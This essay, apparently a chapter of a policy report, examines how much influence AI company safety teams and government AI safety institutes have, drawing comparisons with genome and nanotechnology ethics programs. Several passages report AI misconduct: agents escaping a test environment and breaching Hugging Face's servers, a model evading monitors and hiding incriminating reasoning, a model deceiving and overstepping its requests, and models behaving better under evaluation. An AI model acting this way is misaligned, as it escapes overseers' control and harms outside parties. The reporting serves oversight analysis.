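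## How much influence do safety teams inside AI companies have?

An AI developer, unlike the British institute, can stop the release of its own models, and its employees may be able to persuade it to. Company safety teams study, test or reduce the risks of their employer's models. They resemble embedded units more than the government institutes do, because the organization they examine pays them, controls what they see and can dismiss them.

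In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model after alignment tests, which is the best evidence so far that safety teams have influence. Three days later, news broke that the company had dismissed three safety researchers.

### Safety work that improves the product

Many safety researchers at AI companies build techniques that the product needs, which few ethicists at genome or nanoscience centers did. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, published a way to train AI on people's judgments of its behavior, so that it could pursue goals that are hard to write down as a formula. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a text-prediction program into ChatGPT.

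In a newer example, OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during agent tasks that last hours. When it trained a model to remember instructions better, the model also stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI also built a monitor that follows everything an agent does and can pause the session if the agent seems to be getting around a restriction.

Changes like these reach level 3 on the scale of influence, because they alter how a model is built. But customers want an agent that remembers its instructions, so OpenAI might have made the same change without a safety team. Safety teams' influence is easier to judge when their work conflicts with the company's commercial interests.

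### Google's ethical AI team

Google's ethical AI team, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, was closer to an ethics unit. In 2019 they and their colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. AI companies now commonly publish similar documents with new models, so the team has a good claim to level 4, a change in rules of conduct.

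The team had less success when it questioned the technology itself. In late 2020, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google ended her employment, which the company called a resignation and Gebru called a firing. In February 2021, Google dismissed Mitchell, who had been looking for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru, and said Mitchell had moved confidential documents out of the company. Google kept building large language models, so the paper probably led to no more than discussion there (level 6).

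Unlike the genome project's grantees, who worked for universities, Gebru needed her employer's approval to publish.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at Meta, Google and OpenAI. Executives support a safety team for a while, then lose interest and gradually cut its funding. Some members speak out, and the company disbands the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. This is a journalist's generalization from famous cases, and a team that quietly kept its budget would be unlikely to become famous.

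### The superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years.

That was a far larger share than the genome program's 5 percent, although computing power and grant money are hard to compare. But no law protected it, so OpenAI could change its mind, and outsiders could not check how much computing power the team got.

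Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reportedly disbanded the team, which was less than a year old. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024), he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reports that Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time before reaching "a breaking point".

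Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, which is reason to treat this criticism with some caution. But the move also kept part of the research going. His plans for the new team, quoted in Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism* (2024), included "weak-to-strong generalization", a method the superalignment team had worked on.

OpenAI's superalignment team chose its own research questions. But there is no public evidence that it changed or delayed any of OpenAI's models, so it is hard to rate its influence on the rest of the company above level 6.

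### The slowdown of August 2026

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* prohibits the company from releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

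The procedure was publicly tested in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its work on a model called Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead.

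This was a delay, so it belongs at level 1. The rule was written before the case arose, which makes it more likely that the company's safety procedure had an effect. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for the slowdown. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that public failure, OpenAI might have slowed down even without a framework.

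The delay was also short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra a Critical model on September 1, and the company released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the new model was better aligned than the previous one, with monitors flagging serious misbehavior about half as often in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and safety staff read this "chain of thought" to catch bad intentions. The same tests found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI said it took the trend seriously but still released the model.

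### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back.

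This is also level 1, and it is stronger evidence than the August slowdown. A company in close competition gave up a planned release because of faults it had found in its own tests.

It is less clear who made the decision. Jain explained it in public but may not have had the final say, which under the 2025 framework would have belonged to the company's leadership. *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, an article on the little-known site Intelligibberish that relays a report in The Information, says that safety staff answer to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. If so, the executive responsible for producing new models also manages the people who may object to them.

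It is also unclear which rule applied. The framework's High and Critical levels measure dangerous capabilities, whereas Jain's reasons concerned alignment. In August, OpenAI had told Axios that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). For GPT-6 Astra, it had added a "blocking alignment evaluation", a test that a model must pass before staff can use it inside the company. GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed this test or a later one, but outsiders cannot tell from the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" what standard it missed.

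Other pressures may have made the decision easier. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so OpenAI already had a strong new product. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. The delay turned out to be modest, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026, *AI #195*). Customers would not want a deceptive agent either, so OpenAI's safety and commercial interests at least partly overlapped.

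On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposes requiring developers to document a model's safety before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI describes full "safety cases", the structured arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration. If the documents became compulsory, safety staff could influence whether training continues as well as whether a model goes on sale.

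### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The three people OpenAI dismissed were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give details or connect the dismissals to METR. The company also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

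The researchers gave three different accounts:

- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said.
- Wang said the reason given was access to an executive's email. The company had granted this access for recruiting, and Wang had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so.
- Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, and said that the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. Their joint letter says Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

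Both sides could be partly right. Someone whose job is to brief an outside auditor can easily break a rule on confidential information, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Outsiders would need to see the policies and the investigation's findings to judge. Wang's account doesn't involve METR, so the three dismissals may have had different causes.

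In the letter, which they published on October 8, the three also denied leaking to The Information concerns about monitoring Astra. They wrote that abrupt dismissals were making other employees afraid to speak, and feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access.

OpenAI did not end that work. On November 16 it named METR as one of four outside organizations whose staff would assess its models from inside the company. But the fear of limited access had some basis. On September 12 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers thought the new program fell far short of that promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed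 the program and the choice of evaluators but agreed that it did not meet Altman's promise.

The letter counts as discussion, level 6, because there is no evidence that it changed the terms for METR or how OpenAI monitors its models. The dismissals may matter more for their effect on other safety staff. A researcher who has seen a colleague escorted from the building may decide not to call an auditor, and nobody outside the company would know.

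### The resignations

OpenAI had been losing safety leaders before the dismissals. By August, its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left after less than a year. Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems, had also left, as had two other senior figures, Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal. Axios does not report their reasons, so we can't assume they all left in protest.

Some later resignations came with public criticism of the companies. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, September 2026, *AISN #81*). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary (Digital Market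 Reports, October 2026, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*).

The departures may have had some effect on OpenAI's plans. Siddiqui reports that Altman told staff in September about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, after resignations, warnings from former researchers and reports of agents escaping from tests. So far this is level 6, because Altman has talked about a pause but the companies haven't agreed on one.

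Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. If Freedman is right, the possibility of resignations helped bring about a level 1 change. This is one outsider's opinion, but it is plausible because a company that needs scarce researchers has a reason to keep them satisfied.

### Whether to leave or stay

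On October 8, the day the three researchers published their letter, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies (Yoshua Bengio, October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*).

The history of these teams gives that advice some support. Safety staff help make better products, and even when executives ignore them, their presence can reassure customers and governments. People who leave can also speak more freely, and Coxon's resignation drew much public attention to AI risk.

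The strongest reason for safety researchers to stay at AI companies is what happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. Before the model reached the public, someone had to design the tests, notice the deception and argue that it was serious. An outside critic could have done none of this in time. If the most worried people resigned, the company would still run tests, but less worried people would choose the passing score. Researchers who stay can sometimes voice their concerns publicly, too. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the risk of human extinction within a decade at above 10 percent, while judging current models to be low-risk.

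Resigning also uses up a person's leverage. If many employees credibly threaten to leave, they may slow a company down, but once they have left they can rely only on public opinion and the law. The case for staying is therefore good for people who can affect a release or a training run, but much weaker for those whose warnings never reach decision-makers. Employees may find it hard to tell which group they are in.

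### What outsiders cannot see

Most of a safety team's successes and failures probably happen in private. OpenAI's leadership can reject a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, and the public may never hear of it. A developer can postpone an unannounced model, or change a training method after a warning, without disclosing it. Outsiders mostly learn about canceled launches, dismissals and angry resignations, which are unlikely to be typical.

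Employees may not be free to speak publicly about risks. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI. He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish.

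The assessors who began work at OpenAI in November may reveal a little more. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether models do so in tests or in internal use, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice. OpenAI limits what the team can see but has agreed to let Apollo explain those limits publicly.

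## Which lessons carry over to AI safety institutes?

OpenAI shelved a model after its own safety tests, but most earlier ethics and safety units had no comparable decision that they could delay. The table compares the main cases, and its last column gives the strongest influence each case probably had, from 1 (affecting whether scientists do the work at all) to 6 (prompting discussion only).

| Case | Source of money | Who appointed the unit | What decision waited on it | When it entered | Highest level |
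|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome project's ethics program | 3 to 5 percent of the project's budget | NIH and the Department of Energy | None | At the start | 2 for a clinical study, 3 for genome research |
| Rice nanoscience center | National Science Foundation (NSF) grant | Nobody; the director took up safety herself | None | About two years after opening | 2 |
| Erik Fisher's visitors in laboratories | NSF grant | Fisher's program, with the laboratories' consent | None | During projects | 3, in a few studies |
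| Cornell nanotechnology facility | NSF grant to the facility | The facility | None | When a new grant began | 6 |
| Systems biology institutes | Outside grants for visiting social scientists | No unit | None | After the institutes opened | 6 |
| SynBERC | NSF grant to the center | The center, to meet an NSF condition | None | At the start | 6 |
| British and American AI safety institutes | Government budgets | Government departments | None by law | Mostly just before release | 3 |
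| OpenAI's safety staff | The company | The company's executives | Internal use and release of some models | During development and before release | 1 |

OpenAI was the only case in which a decision had to wait for safety tests, and only its staff reached level 1. This suggests that authority matters more than money or closeness to the scientists, but eight cases are too few to prove it. OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to sell a deceptive model, and the Rice center reached level 2 without any unit.

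### Guaranteed money does not bring authority

Congress protected by law the ethics program's share of the genome project's budget, but the program's working group could not publish a statement without the genome center's cooperation. OpenAI promised its superalignment team a much larger share of its resources, but the team lasted less than a year.

Money still matters, because people cannot study a subject for long without it. Dolan and colleagues point out that before the genome program, scholars studying a new technology's social effects had almost no literature to draw on. Other countries copied the program's practice of reserving money for this research. In 2001, for example, the Dutch government set aside 4 percent of a €189 million genomics budget for it. The two American centers for nanotechnology in society had no protected share, and social research on nanotechnology shrank after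 their grants ended in 2015.

A legislature could make it harder for a new minister to close an AI safety institute by protecting its budget for several years. But the institute would still need a separate legal right to see companies' models. Britain's extra £120 million for its institute, for example, does not oblige any company to cooperate.

### Proposals to reserve a share of AI spending

The best-known proposal asks for far more than the genome program ever received. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety. It justified the one-third share by the stakes rather than by an estimate of how much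 useful safety research there was to fund.

Most of the proposed research is technical, such as working out what happens inside a model or testing it for dangerous abilities. NIH gave the genome program's ethics money to scholars at universities, but a company would probably spend most of its one-third share on its own staff. A larger share could therefore fund less criticism from independent scholars.

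Other proposals would reserve computing power. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, wants minimum shares for customers and for safety research that outsiders can see. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks where the computing power for safety research should come from. In Gan's economic model, a company starts with 50 percent of its computing power in research on stronger models, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in serving customers. Any extra computing power for safety research has to come from one of the other two uses.

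If a company takes computing power for safety research from its customers, they lose services now, but stronger models arrive on schedule. If it takes the power from research on stronger models, progress slows and safety researchers have more time before each new danger appears. Customers then wait longer for better models, and for the computing power the company could give them once research no longer needed it. Gan finds that taking power from customers does less harm if they could use most of that freed power immediately. Otherwise, some should also come from research on stronger models. In both cases, doing much of the safety research early helps, because what researchers learn reduces every later risk.

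In Gan's main scenario, customers give up services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the period, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption, so these figures are useful for comparing funding rules but not as a forecast.

The hardest part of any such rule is deciding what counts as safety research. Gan notes that outsiders can measure computing power more easily than they could tell safety research from other research, and that real safety work can also make models more capable. OpenAI's training to help models remember instructions made them both safer and more capable. The nanotechnology initiative had a similar problem on a smaller scale, when outside reviewers found that the US government had greatly overstated its safety research. A company that had to spend a third of its budget on safety would have much more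 to gain from relabeling other work as safety research. An AI safety institute could audit the spending, but only if it could see the company's internal project records.

### A unit has more influence when a decision must wait for it

Stanford University has tried this with academic AI research. In 2020, its faculty set up the Ethics and Society Review, and the university's institute for human-centered AI agreed to hold back certain grants until the review was complete. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year.

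Under US rules, ordinary review boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's results, but the Stanford review covers them. Applicants write a page or more about how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. At least two faculty members read each proposal, and the panel can approve it, ask for a written reply or meet the researchers. When one team proposed AI tutors, the panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. The team committed to designing the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present.

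The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported all 41. Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58 percent of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design, as did 67 percent of those who had been through at least one round of replies.

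Interviews with 16 researchers suggest a smaller effect. Four could name a concrete change. One of these four said the team might rebuild its whole approach around privacy, which would be level 2. Six expected the review to affect their projects later, and five thought it had changed nothing. The remaining researcher said the panel's comments might have helped, but the team had already collected its data.

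The survey left out the large grants, and a third of the small projects did not reply. Respondents judged their own work, and nobody had measured their attitudes beforehand. A few had applied for the grant because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The people who designed the review also ran the study, although they brought in outside researchers for the interviews. The 58 percent therefore shows that many researchers found the review useful, but it is weak evidence of how often the review changed research.

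By November 2024 the review had grown to cover more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funding, according to Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024). The people who run the review wrote that response, and they argue that a compulsory review reaches researchers who would never volunteer for one. In one case, a team that wanted to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realized that someone could use its tool to design poisons. The panel pressed for stronger precautions. The team consulted officials and companies, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel for more help.

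Stanford's panel had no veto, because the funding program kept the final decision. But researchers had to answer the panel's questions before they got their money, and that may have been enough to make them take the questions seriously.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further in the 1970s. It threatened to ban recombinant DNA research unless a local board could agree on acceptable rules, as Aidinoff and Kaiser describe in *We've Been Here Before*. The board met in public twice a week in the autumn of 1976. Its rules added a local biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections to the federal requirements, and the city council adopted them unanimously in February 1977. Cambridge then became a center of the biotechnology industry. Having Harvard and MIT nearby surely helped, but the rules evidently did not drive companies away.

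A body with the power to delay can still give way under pressure, as the hospital's review board did in the RP11 case. People may also use a technology in settings the body doesn't control. American courts have mostly kept lie detector results out of criminal trials, but Aidinoff and Kaiser cite a 1983 estimate that employers outside the federal government used more than a million of these tests a year.

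A law could require an AI company to wait to release a model until an institute has tested it and the company has answered the findings in writing. The institute would need a deadline, so that it couldn't block a model just by being short of staff. The rule should also cover models that a company uses only internally, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers from a test environment. AI developers don't need government grants, so a government couldn't copy Stanford's method without legislation or other leverage.

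### Safety work spreads when it earns scientific credit

Many nanotechnologists resented Vicki Colvin's warnings about risk but welcomed "safety by design", which gave chemists a result they could publish. The iGEM competition's medals similarly made safety work attractive to students.

Researchers can be motivated by fear of embarrassment as well as by credit. In the Stanford survey, 73 percent of respondents thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely. One engineer said the team had sat down to think of bad uses for its technology because it did not want to be embarrassed in front of the panel.

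Credit can also draw researchers toward whatever is easiest to measure, as in the buckyball tests on cells. AI tests can miss things too. Bengio and colleagues point out that a test can show a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails the test may still succeed in a slightly different setting.

AI safety researchers already get some credit from engineers, who accept a successful attack on a safeguard as evidence. An institute therefore has less need to win respect for safety work than Colvin did. It could do more good by giving people credit for rechecking old results, including the institute's own, as Christie Sayes rechecked her buckyball findings.

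### Research and policy advice need a route between them

The genome project's working group lacked the standing to make policy, and the outside committee of 1996 recommended separating policymaking from research. In the best example of how this separation can work, the program's research reached the Myriad patent case through a health department committee.

But separation made it easier for research to go unused. Dolan and colleagues report that in 2005, eight years after the working group ended, the program's advisers listed turning research into policy as a persistent problem. The British AI institute has combined the two jobs with some success, since its directors could write directly to the prime minister. A slow committee would be a particular problem for AI because a company might replace a model before the committee had finished reading about it.

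An AI safety institute can probably keep advising ministers. Its testers could report what a model did, and ministers could decide whether the risk was acceptable and reply publicly by a fixed date.

The American center shows the danger of combining testing with advocacy. The Commerce Department has also told it to oppose some foreign regulations, so readers of its unfavorable findings on DeepSeek had reason to question its impartiality, even if the tests were sound.

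### Appointments and publication need protection

The genome center and Google both had power over the people studying them. Francis Collins, who ran the genome center, could add a member to the working group meant to advise on the social effects of the center's research. Google told Timnit Gebru to withdraw a paper about the kind of technology the company was building.

Some organizations have published unwelcome findings without formal protection. Companies paid most of the International Council on Nanotechnology's costs, but it still reported that their safety practices needed work. The British AI institute disclosed its failed test within a week. But this openness depends on who is in charge, and an institute's next director might be more cautious.

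An AI safety institute needs protection from its own government as well as from companies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the British institute's mandate changed twice in 15 months, and argues that renaming the institute removed civil society's concerns from its scope. The paper still rates the institute's accountability as "adequate" because the institute has published evaluations and shared its testing software.

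Fixed terms for directors would help, as would a waiting period before senior staff could join a developer. The institute could publish its results by default and let an independent reviewer settle disputes over what to remove. Early nuclear research shows why the reviewer should be independent. Aidinoff and Kaiser accept that some nuclear secrets needed protection, but describe how the US classification system became a way to silence critics, whose lawyers often could not see the relevant information.

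### Embedded units rarely ask whether the work should go ahead

The ethicists in the hemochromatosis study worked on questions the funder had set, and Fisher's students mostly discussed small decisions. Paul Rabinow did ask synthetic biologists to reconsider the purpose of their field, but with little effect.

Stanford's panel had more leverage but still let every project continue, although at least one member wanted to veto several of them. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, 11 agreed to some extent that the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal. Some engineers were wary, and one argued that people would do such research anyway, so investigating the problems was more important than trying to prevent the work.

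OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against this lesson, because people inside the company helped stop a release. But they were judging one model, not deciding whether OpenAI should keep building more capable ones, and Astra's successor came out in November.

An AI safety institute is not well placed to decide that either. It can test whether known safeguards work, but voters and legislators have to weigh the risks against the benefits. The Cambridge board is a better model for this question because it included people who did not do the research and the city was prepared to say no. An institute should also make clear that passing its tests does not mean a model is approved for sale.

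Bengio and colleagues would ask the question at every important step. They want developers to show that their plans keep risks within limits set by governments, so the answer would be "no" until a developer had shown this.

### Where the comparison fails

Private ownership is the largest difference between AI and the earlier fields. Governments paid for most of the earlier research and could attach conditions to their grants. The genome project is most useful as a precedent in the years when it was racing a private company, Celera, because AI developers face this kind of competition all the time. During that race, the project's leaders gave up the mosaic of donors.

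AI also moves much faster than genomics did. The genome project's ethics researchers could spend several years studying one genetic test, while OpenAI released one model and shelved the next within a month. Few grant panels could choose a project in that time. Bengio and colleagues suggest writing rules in advance that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain abilities.

Genome scientists released their data daily, whereas AI companies and their testers have to keep some methods and results secret. But secrecy can itself reveal that research is important. In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, which made atomic bombs possible. According to Aidinoff and Kaiser, Soviet physicists noticed that American papers on fission had become scarce, took this as confirmation of fission's military importance and pressed their government to act.

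When national security is at stake, governments can overrule both the institute and the company, as the US government did when it asked American developers to withhold models from the British institute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* also reports that the United States had withdrawn from joint testing, and calls the coordinating role of the international network of institutes "increasingly nominal". None of the earlier ethics units lost access to a laboratory for reasons like these.

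The institutes also work outside the laboratory. They usually receive a model after its developer has chosen the data and training methods, so most of their influence comes late. Bengio and colleagues want auditors to work on site, with full access to a model from the start of its development. This would let them influence earlier decisions but also expose them to the pressures that embedded units face.

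AI safety is mostly a technical field, so its researchers are less likely than social scientists to study who benefits from AI or who should control it. An AI model may also behave better when it detects an evaluation, whereas a buckyball was just as toxic whether or not Colvin was measuring it.

### Whether historical comparisons are useful

Some writers think the genome project is a good model for AI. In *An ELSI for AI* (*Science*, 2025), the sociologist Alondra Nelson proposed an ethics program similar to the genome project's. *Participation at the core* (2025), a Making Science Public post, summarizes the proposal as ethics research that is part of technical work, steady funding, community involvement and careful collection of evidence. It supports these aims but argues that the old methods are probably not enough. Most people can picture gene editing as cutting DNA, but few can follow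 how a developer turns fairness into a quantity for a model to maximize. Public consultation on AI has therefore mostly dealt with its uses, and experts have kept control of the design.

In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Lilian Coral calls the genome project a "playbook" for AI. Coral wants money for ethics research, a publicly funded open model, and an international agreement like the one on daily release of genome data. Coral also criticizes the American AI safety institute for concentrating on risk, and thinks comparisons with nuclear weapons have encouraged countries to hoard AI technology. The proposal for an agreement overlooks that daily release worked partly because it helped the laboratories do their own research. A company that gives away its best model, by contrast, helps its competitors and possibly criminals.

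*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, defends the nuclear comparison as useful but acknowledges that it is contested. It also warns that AI may change so quickly that the best comparison is out of date before researchers finish studying it.

Aidinoff and Kaiser recommend using several comparisons at once and paying attention to the differences. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, does this by comparing AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that none is a perfect match. Vermeer thinks international controls like those on nuclear technology may be suitable if dangerous AI needs scarce equipment that governments can monitor. If dangerous AI is easy to obtain, genetic engineering may be a better guide.

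Both descriptions fit AI at different times. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, but in the British institute's tests, freely downloadable models catch up on cyber tasks within months. Controls on the leading companies can therefore gain some time, but governments also need to prepare for many more people having the same abilities.
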